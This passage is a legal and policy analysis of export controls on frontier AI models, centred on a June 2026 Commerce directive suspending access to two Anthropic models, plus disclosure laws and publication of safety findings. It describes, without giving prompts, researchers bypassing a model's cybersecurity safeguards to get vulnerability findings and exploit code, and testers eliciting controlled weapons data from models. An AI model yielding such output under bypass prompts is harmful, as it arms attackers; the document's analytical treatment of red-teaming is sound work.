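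The best-documented case of export controls shutting out a developer's foreign staff began on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, also covered deemed exports. No weapons test prompted it. Lutnick did not explain the order, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from carrying out certain cybersecurity tasks.

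Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers and barred its own foreign employees from using them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the restrictions as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Two weeks later, Lutnick dropped the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

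During those two weeks, the exceptions for allies did not help. A Canadian safety researcher who could have read most toxin transcripts without a license could not use the models at all. Any foreign engineers who normally worked on the safeguard that had reportedly failed could not help test a repair on the model itself. Homeland Security Newswire warns that the government could impose the same restrictions on a future model from any company.

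The episode makes it more plausible that export law can quickly disrupt safety work. It is weaker evidence for Bloomfield and colleagues' argument, which is about the ordinary rules on biological information and the time a routine license takes. The June order restricted access to the models themselves, apparently because of cyberattacks. Even a generous exemption for sharing test results might not have protected Anthropic's staff from it.

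The shortage of recorded delays doesn't prove that they are rare. Federal law generally keeps license applications confidential, and companies have little desire to publicize their compliance problems. If a developer never applies because its lawyers advise against the transfer, there is no application to count. Lehane's letter was meant for public release and omits confidential business information, which may explain why it gives no details of any license applications. But OpenAI was asking the government to change the rules, and it could have strengthened its case without revealing anything hazardous by stating how long it had waited for a license and what its testers had been unable to do in the meantime.

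## The view that export controls should bind AI developers

Supporters of this view care more about what information can do than about who produced it. If a foreign weapons program obtains a working method for making a toxin, the danger is the same whether an engineer emailed the method or a chatbot wrote it. If a rule restrained only the engineer, the program could still get the method from the chatbot, which would be easier.

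The Law Reform Institute develops this argument in its Just Security article. Khawam and Schnabel, who work at the institute, also helped write the complaint about slow licenses. The two positions are compatible, since the rules can cover chatbots even if the licensing process needs repair. The institute is concerned that an adversary doesn't have to steal a model's weights to benefit from it, because an ordinary account may be enough. A capable model could also be more useful than a leaked document, since it can revise a design or help a user work out why something failed. Investigators can trace a shipment or an email, but a chatbot conversation leaves them little to find because the main record is on the developer's own servers.

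### When an answer is an export

Suppose a chemist in a country outside the Australia Group asks an American company's AI model how to produce a listed toxin, and the model gives him a detailed, unpublished method. An American who emailed him the same method would need a license. Neither the EAR nor the ITAR makes an exception for machine-written text, so the institute concludes that the model's answer can be an export too. If the chemist were living in California on a work visa, the answer would be a deemed export. The exclusion for published information probably wouldn't apply, because the model wrote the answer for one person, not for the public.

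Every export has an exporter, who must get the license and pay any fine for exporting without one. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR don't define the term but use it for whoever controls the export and must obtain authorization. The chemist is the recipient, so he can't be the exporter. The institute therefore thinks the exporter is probably the developer, which decides who may open an account, what the filters block and whether to offer the model abroad at all. The developer could still be liable if a user tricked the model into answering, because the government can impose civil fines without proving fault.

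A developer could reply that the definition seems to be written for a person who decides to send a particular item, and that nobody at the company chose to send the chemist that answer or knew the model would write it. This is a reasonable objection to punishing the company severely. It is less convincing as a reading of the definition, because it would mean that controlled information left the country without anyone exporting it. But neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on the point when the institute wrote.

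The institute limits its conclusion to models that the developer runs on its own servers. Someone abroad who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a local computer, so no American company sends them the answer. If an American user forwards a chatbot's answer to a friend abroad, the user is presumably the exporter.

### What the institute's test found

The institute tested models from four US developers, and all the models gave answers that would probably count as ITAR technical data. This suggests that the problem already exists.

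The institute calls the test a proof of concept, not a benchmark, and the result is easy to overstate. Each model had to give such an answer in only one category of the US Munitions List, which is an easy standard to meet because the list runs from firearms to spacecraft. The article gives no rate, so controlled answers might have been common or rare. Nobody built anything from the answers to check they were right, and a design that would fail may not count as technical data. The institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the ITAR, which was sensible but means nobody outside the institute can repeat the test.

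The test may understate the problem, because a determined adversary would try to get past safeguards and the testers did not. The article cites research in which professional red-teamers got past safeguards more than 70 percent of the time. The test supports the modest claim that public models can produce text an experienced classifier would want to control, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon with that text.

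### Liability as a reason to test

A company can face a civil fine even for a violation it didn't know about, so Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel expect liability to make companies test their models more carefully. The law therefore gives companies a reason to test, even though part of their complaint is that it keeps some foreign specialists out of the tests.

The incentive works only if the company can act on what it finds. The institute acknowledges that deciding whether one answer is controlled can take an expert hours. The decision also depends on the user's nationality, which users can lie about, and their location, which they can hide. A developer could avoid the problem by blocking every subject on the control lists, but those lists cover much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, and its customers might move to Chinese models that have no such restrictions. The institute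 therefore thinks the government shouldn't demand perfect compliance. It recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest, with incentives for companies to build good internal controls.

This advice is easiest to follow for weapons of mass destruction. A developer that refuses to tell anyone how to weaponize a pathogen doesn't need to know a user's nationality. Some legitimate researchers will lose useful answers, but they are few compared with the engineers who would lose them under a ban on everything in the control lists. The case for binding developers is therefore much stronger for CBRN information than for controlled information in general.

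Prosecutors, like private plaintiffs, can also use a company's test records against it. If the company has seen its model give out controlled information and keeps offering the model to foreign users without fixing it, prosecutors could argue that later exports were willful.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

As far as is publicly known, the government has not penalized a developer for a model's answer. But its June 2026 order went further in one respect, by cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff from two whole models.

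Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

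Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Its license requirement applied until further notice and "to any destination worldwide", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

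Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer. Over the following weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

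On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for litigators, sued the US government over the directive. The company employs developers in Canada, whom the directive would have barred from using Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not regain the position it lost to competitors, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company asked the federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

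Three days later Lutnick sent the second letter, which exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement on Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, although Fable 5 was better protected than Mythos 5. The difference makes some sense, since the government knew who was using Mythos 5 but could not know who was using Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

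He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk of diversion, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of serious weaknesses. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organizations, and Anthropic continued to consult the government about widening access.

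Legion then dropped its claims voluntarily (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

### The government's justification

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes in an article on Mondaq. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, under which the Commerce Department may set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS may tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

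Lutnick's stated fear that such users would get hold of the models was plausible. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a bypass had made that ability available through Fable 5, anyone with an account could have used it. Writing and publishing a rule would have taken months.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also presented the directive as a last resort, saying that officials had first asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and the company's, which is that a tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of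 the risks and not on a phone call from a company, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to CAISI as evidence of the government's ability to assess models.

The order's worldwide scope is easier to defend than critics allow. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that users can easily disguise their location with a commercial privacy service. This makes it hard for companies to comply, but it also gives a government worried about Chinese intelligence a reason not to limit the order to accounts in China.

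The evidence for the specific danger is weaker. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it. The government has not published its evaluation. Its best remaining argument is that officials could not know on June 12 whether the same technique would give access to something more dangerous, and that they lifted the order within three weeks. This argument supports a short emergency pause better than it supports a license requirement with no end date or stated conditions for removal.

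### Whether using a model is an export

Most of the legal objections are to extending controls from a model to its use. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might try to control.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on those of Fable 5 would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

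Access to the running model is much harder to treat as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website in 2026, and companies rely on them widely. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model.

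The government might answer that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay finds a close parallel in ordinary software. With enough work, skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

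In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote. The firm infers from it that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is fair but not decisive, since members may vote for a bill to settle doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

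The third possible target of export controls is a model's answers, and the objections are much weaker here. The opinions on remote access assume that the provider transfers no technology. But if a model writes out a method for producing a listed toxin, the user actually receives the information that the EAR control. A court could therefore reject the directive of June 12 and still accept the Law Reform Institute's argument.

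The government could not easily have defended the directive by pointing to the answers, however. Lutnick's letter didn't mention particular answers or any listed item that they would help someone make. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet are, again, only potential access. The government would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters were so poor that only a complete ban could keep controlled answers from foreign users, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that poor.

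A directive about a CBRN finding would be easier to justify than this one in some respects. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has often used is-informed letters where an export might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, typically to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. The model's answer would also be clearly linked to a listed item, since pathogens and toxins are on the control list by name. But those letters concerned particular buyers, so an order covering every foreign person would still be unusual, and BIS would still have to explain why using the model is an export.

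### Control by private letter

Other critics object more to how the government acted than to its aim. Nothing about the directive appeared in the Federal Register, as the National Law Review points out, so other developers could not learn from it what they had to avoid. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they ask whether other available models had the same abilities, whether the Commerce Department had tested them to the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement removed. They also ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for emerging technologies.

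Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. BIS normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments about license applications, but not necessarily about is-informed letters. That may justify the lack of review on the military intelligence ground, but it doesn't explain how BIS could skip the process for emerging technologies if it also relied on the emerging technology provision.

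The absence of a rule is more troubling because the government treated developers differently. It did not impose the same controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment, and the Amazon report provides an independent reason for it. But published criteria would have helped outsiders judge whether it was. Without them, a developer has little basis for deciding whether a weakness is serious enough to bring a similar letter, and that uncertainty may affect how willingly it reports one.

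Mayer Brown suggests a better method, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a temporary control-list entry covering every model with those features. Anthropic, the company that the directive targeted, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. It was asking for such a law. The dispute is therefore narrower than it looked in June, since hardly anyone involved argued that developers should be free of government control.

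### After the rule of November 19, 2026

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained an unenforced control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had introduced it, requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies. The control could also apply to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the data center used American AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but left the text in place. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

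The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. This removed the entire control on model weights, including the provision on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight notes.

Under the new rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. One reason BIS gives is that such companies could train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction. The requirement applies mainly to exporting the chips, not to using them remotely, though a data center that later takes on such customers may also need a license. This gives the control a firmer legal basis than the June directive had, because sending a chip across a border is an export under any reading of the law.

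Since the weights control was removed, no entry on the list requires a license for weights simply because they belong to an advanced model, but BIS can still require a developer to get one for unlisted items if it sees a risk of a prohibited use. CSET gives the example of a foreign company that plans to send an American model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile. BIS could tell the company that it needs a license, and would probably refuse to grant one.

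The rescission did not affect the controls on information about pathogens, toxins and weapons, which never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. The Law Reform Institute's argument about models' answers is as strong as before, and still untested. A developer whose model gives a foreign user a working method for making a listed toxin may have broken the law, but no agency has said how much filtering would be enough. In the meantime, BIS can send another letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate with the government before a release.

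## The view that findings should be published

Advocates of publication want people outside the company and the government to see how a developer tested its model for weapons risks and what it found. Few of them want the model's dangerous answers published. They argue that publishing the rest is useful, that export law mostly allows it, and that the First Amendment would protect it if officials tried to stop it.

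Amazon's uplift study illustrates how outsiders can use a published method. Because Amazon disclosed its decision rules, a critic can object that a tenth of the scale is too high a bar, or that trained scientists would have gained more from the model than the non-experts Amazon recruited. If Amazon had announced only that its repaired model stayed below the thresholds, the critic would have had no method to examine. Rivals also benefit, because a developer that reads about another company's trouble with radiological plans has a reason to test its own model on the same subject, even if it never sees the plans.

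Some legislators have accepted this argument. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on advanced AI models, includes the legislature's finding that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The law firm Akerman compares a similar Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the government requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. The comparison slightly overstates the public's ability to judge, since far fewer people can assess a virology benchmark than a balance sheet. The public would depend on a small number of specialists to read and explain the reports.

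### Whether publishing can free controlled information

As the ricin transcript example showed, a company may be able to post information online that it could not show to a single Canadian employee. Whether it can deliberately remove controls on information by publishing it depends on which rules apply.

Under the EAR, publishing a finding generally removes it from control. BIS answered a similar question in guidance printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), about a scientist who wanted to publish controlled research in a foreign journal. The scientist did not need a license to send the paper abroad, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The current rule in the eCFR also does not require permission to publish. It makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which can stay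 under control after someone posts them. BIS could have added a similar exception for pathogens and toxins but has not.

The rule on manuscripts requires a real intention to publish, so a company can't use it as a pretext, for example by submitting a transcript to a friendly foreign editor and then withdrawing it. The exclusion also does not release an outside tester from a confidentiality agreement or protect anyone from the criminal laws on weapons.

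The ITAR are less clear. Their definition of the public domain, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, requires official approval for general public release, such as posting on a website, but doesn't mention approval in the entries for bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences. On a literal reading, a company could therefore sell a printed report in a shop without approval but would need it to put the same report online.

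The State Department has taken different positions on whether publication requires its authorization. In 1980 it told exporters that its rules did not require them to submit publications for review. In 2015 it proposed a definition of the public domain that excluded anything made public without authorization, and claimed that this was already the law. Many commenters called the proposal censorship, and the department left it out of the rules it adopted the following year. The law firm Centre Law Group still takes the strict view, warning in *Publication is not a Panacea* that information must become public by one of the routes listed in the rules or with the department's explicit authorization.

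A developer therefore can't safely release ITAR technical data by posting it. The developer can ask for approval, but the definition sets no deadline or standard for the decision.

### Encryption code and gun files

The missing deadline and standard matter because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' ideas about cryptography. Courts took up the question in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

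Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing rules, which the Commerce Department had since taken over, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, set no firm deadline and allowed little supervision by the courts. The judges stressed that they were protecting only source code that scientists use to express ideas. Their decision has no force as precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the encryption rules, and the case ended without another ruling on the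 constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a license to export the programs in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the license requirement. The judges said the government could regulate what code makes a computer do if it had a substantial reason and restricted no more speech than necessary. They left the lower court to apply this test to the new export rules.

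Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them offline while officials decided whether the files were technical data. The company sued. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), two of three Fifth Circuit judges refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. They relied on the public interest in national security, and reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were online. The department settled in 2018, and in 2020 the government moved most of the files to the EAR, with the exception for machine-ready files.

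New Jersey also made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. The company challenged that law and lost. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company's files ranged from plain text about assembling a gun to ready-to-print designs, and its complaint did not describe them in enough detail for the court to tell which were purely functional. The trial judge had given the company a chance to add the details, but it declined.

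Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling against Defense Distributed nonetheless improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the federal appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more". This is the losing side's account, and other lawyers may see less conflict between the rulings.

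An ordinary evaluation report is an easier case than any of these because it consists of prose and statistics about a product's safety, and no machine can run it. A court would probably strike down a government requirement to get a license before publishing a developer's conclusions and general method.

Hazardous instructions written in English are also speech, but the government would have much stronger arguments for restricting them. The Fifth Circuit's concern that a file cannot be recalled once it is released applies more strongly to instructions for making a pathogen than to those for making a pistol, and the judge in the *Progressive* case blocked an article because of the danger of the weapon it described. Publishers can also be sued after publication. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for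 contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession that a developer publishing a safety report would not make.

Some evaluations also produce software, such as a script that tries thousands of ways around a safeguard. A developer would be in a weaker legal position publishing the script than publishing a report about it. Under Krause's distinction, the developer should be ready to show that other researchers read the code for its ideas and do not just run it.

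### The Dutch license for a bird-flu paper

The First Amendment does not apply in Europe, where one government has required an export license for a scientific manuscript. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led experiments that produced an H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. His team submitted a paper to *Science*, an American journal. In April 2012 the Dutch government told him that sending the revised manuscript abroad was an export under the EU's dual-use regulation. Erasmus applied for a license under protest and received it within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

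Erasmus went to court anyway, to establish that it had never needed the license. It relied on the regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation is meant to stop the spread of weapons. It found that the research was not basic because it had a practical aim, and that the paper went beyond what others had already published.

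The Amsterdam Court of Appeal set this ruling aside in July 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. Erasmus had received its license, so the judges thought the university no longer had a legal interest in the answer. The 2013 ruling has no legal force, but it is still a warning of how a European court might reason, especially since the current EU regulation keeps both exemptions.

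The Haarlem court asked what was already public when Fouchier's team sent the paper. Under the EAR, an American scientist could have sent the same manuscript to a journal in Rotterdam without a license, because her intention to publish it would have been enough. The Haarlem court's test matters little for a European institute that reports scores and conclusions from its tests of AI models, because such a report does not contain the technology needed to produce anything on the control list. But the institute might need a license to send an American journal a paper that printed a model's accurate, unpublished answers. It would also have difficulty arguing that its work is basic research, because an evaluation is meant to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

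The Dutch government granted the license quickly, but a government with the power to license a paper also has the power to refuse.

### Laws that require disclosure

SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires some developers to publish some of their findings. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its requirement to disclose weapons tests covers developers with annual revenues above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risks include "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They exclude risks from information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Export law has a similar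 exclusion for published information.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this language and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Most of its provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

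The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not itself require them to publish their weapons tests. Much of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that helps companies show they are complying with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the code's duty to publish covers summaries of the company's safety framework and its reports on individual models. Publishing the technical documentation that every general-purpose developer must keep is only recommended, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

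| Law | What the developer must publish about weapons tests | What it may remove | Whether it must explain a removal | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Whatever it needs to remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey federal or state law | Yes, as far as the reason for the removal allows | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep the original for five years |
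| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Yes, on the same terms | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, in machine-readable form, and later a redacted audit report | The same | Yes, on the same terms | An independent auditor |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No equivalent duty | The EU's AI Office |

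The three state laws avoid a direct conflict with export controls. A California developer that finds controlled information in its draft report can remove it "to comply with any federal or state law", then describe "the character and justification of the redaction". If companies follow this rule carefully, readers can tell which redactions export law caused. However, if a company wrote that it had removed a passage because the ITAR controlled it, an attacker would learn that the model had produced something worth controlling. The laws allow for this by requiring an explanation only to the extent that the concern behind the redaction permits.

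A larger weakness is that the states require only summaries. A developer has to explain what it redacts from a document, but it does not have to explain what it leaves out of a summary, which omits most of the evidence by design. A company that writes only "biological testing did not exceed our threshold" has not redacted anything. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive redaction of trade secrets may undercut their disclosures, but a short summary could have the same effect.

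The states can punish some abuses. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to publish a compliant document also counts as a violation. The duty to keep the unredacted original for five years should help investigators check whether a redaction was justified.

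The Illinois auditor will be able to see unredacted versions of what a company has published, subject to precautions such as reading them on the company's premises without taking notes. If those versions contain controlled information and a foreign person works on the audit, the company may still need an export license, since a state law can't waive a federal requirement.

A similar problem could arise in Brussels. Under the code, signatories give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks. A framework describes procedures, so it is unlikely to contain controlled information, but supporting evidence about a particular model might. If an American company sent the office a transcript containing such information, the AI Act's confidentiality rules would protect it, but the company would still need ITAR authorization to send it.

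Developers could also challenge the disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also a controversial opinion. California could reply that a test result is a fact about a product. This argument seems stronger for scores and thresholds than for broad predictions about danger.

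### Publishing without the hazardous content

Opponents object that some true findings help attackers, and that nobody can take them back after publication. Advocates reply that developers can publish their conclusions and methods while withholding the hazardous content, as McCaslin and colleagues do by blacking out a test item. This reply is convincing for the broad summaries that the state laws require, but becomes less so as reports become more precise.

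A statement that a model gave material help with biological plans is of little use to an attacker. Separate scores for each stage of the work could show an attacker where to rely on the model and where a human expert is still needed. A health agency planning its defenses would want the same breakdown. The developer therefore has to decide how much detail to publish, and no simple rule about separating conclusions from content is enough to settle that.

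Publishing methods raises a similar difficulty. To show how hard its testers tried to draw out dangerous answers, a company can safely say that specialists spent two weeks trying and that the model had no safeguards at the time. The exact prompts would be better evidence, but they might let someone else get the same answers. The company can block those prompts before publishing them if the model runs on its own servers, but not if it is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

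Outsiders also can't check the grading without seeing the answers. They may learn that five virologists scored 200 responses, but not whether the virologists scored them correctly. A developer can help by reporting how often the graders agreed and releasing harmless questions of similar difficulty. But high agreement wouldn't rule out a mistake that all the graders made, so someone independent still has to read the hazardous answers.

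The American side of the Fouchier dispute shows how hard it can be to withhold details from a paper and still share them with the people who need them. In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* publish the paper's general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Flu researchers and health officials had legitimate uses for those details, but nobody had a working system for deciding who should receive them and delivering them securely. In March 2012, after the authors revised the paper, a majority of the board supported full publication. The episode suggests that, before a paper comes out, the people withholding its details need a plan for sharing them. It does not prove that partial publication must fail, because the revisions and new information about the risk also influenced the board's decision.

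A public report of a weakness in an AI model's safeguards can prompt other developers to check their own models. But if the company sends them the exact technique in confidence, it is no longer publishing, and the export rules apply to any controlled information it sends.

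## Whether the law is what keeps findings private

Export law keeps a finding private only if the company would otherwise have shared it. This is hard to establish, because the details most likely to need a license are also the ones a careful company would withhold for safety, and often the ones its competitors most want. For example, a lawyer, a safety researcher and a product manager may all object to sending the same transcript to a British tester. If the lawyer withdrew her objection, the company still wouldn't send the transcript, because the other two would object.

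### An illustrative calculation

Silence can become the default even if nobody at the company wants to hide anything. The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate. Suppose a developer shares a finding only if

benefit to the developer > (chance of a violation × penalty) + cost of legal review.

Suppose sharing a finding would be worth $50,000 to a developer, perhaps because an outside tester would help it repair a safeguard sooner. Its lawyers think there is a 2 percent chance that sharing would violate an export rule. The penalty would be $1 million, so the expected penalty is $20,000. Legal review costs another $100,000. Sharing would therefore cost $120,000 and leave the developer $70,000 worse off, so it keeps the finding private even though sharing it would very probably be lawful.

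The finding might have been worth $10 million to society, for example by helping rivals and health agencies prepare. That doesn't change the decision, because the developer receives only $50,000.

Now suppose that clearer rules reduce the chance of a violation to 0.2 percent and the cost of the review to $10,000. The expected penalty falls to $2,000, and sharing leaves the developer $38,000 better off. Most of the improvement comes from the cheaper review, which alone would leave the developer with a $20,000 gain, while the lower chance of a violation alone would still leave it with a $52,000 loss.

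The law allows a $1 million penalty, but that is probably too high for an honest mistake, since BIS is often lenient. But the calculation also leaves out prison, the loss of export privileges and a manager's fear of taking the blame.

It also treats sharing as all or nothing, though a developer can often send a score instead of a transcript at little legal risk. It assigns the full cost of the review to one finding, though a company can reuse much of the advice. It leaves out the costs of staying silent, such as penalties under the new state disclosure laws. Finally, the $10 million should be society's gain minus the expected harm from a leak. That figure could be negative for an accurate toxin recipe sent to a careless recipient, in which case society would be better off if the developer didn't share it.

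Whether the law keeps a finding private depends mainly on how much the developer would benefit from sharing it, after subtracting the commercial and reputational harm. If this net benefit is zero or negative, the developer will keep the finding private even if Congress repeals every export control. Export law changes the outcome only when the net benefit is positive but smaller than the legal burden of sharing.

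### Other reasons for secrecy

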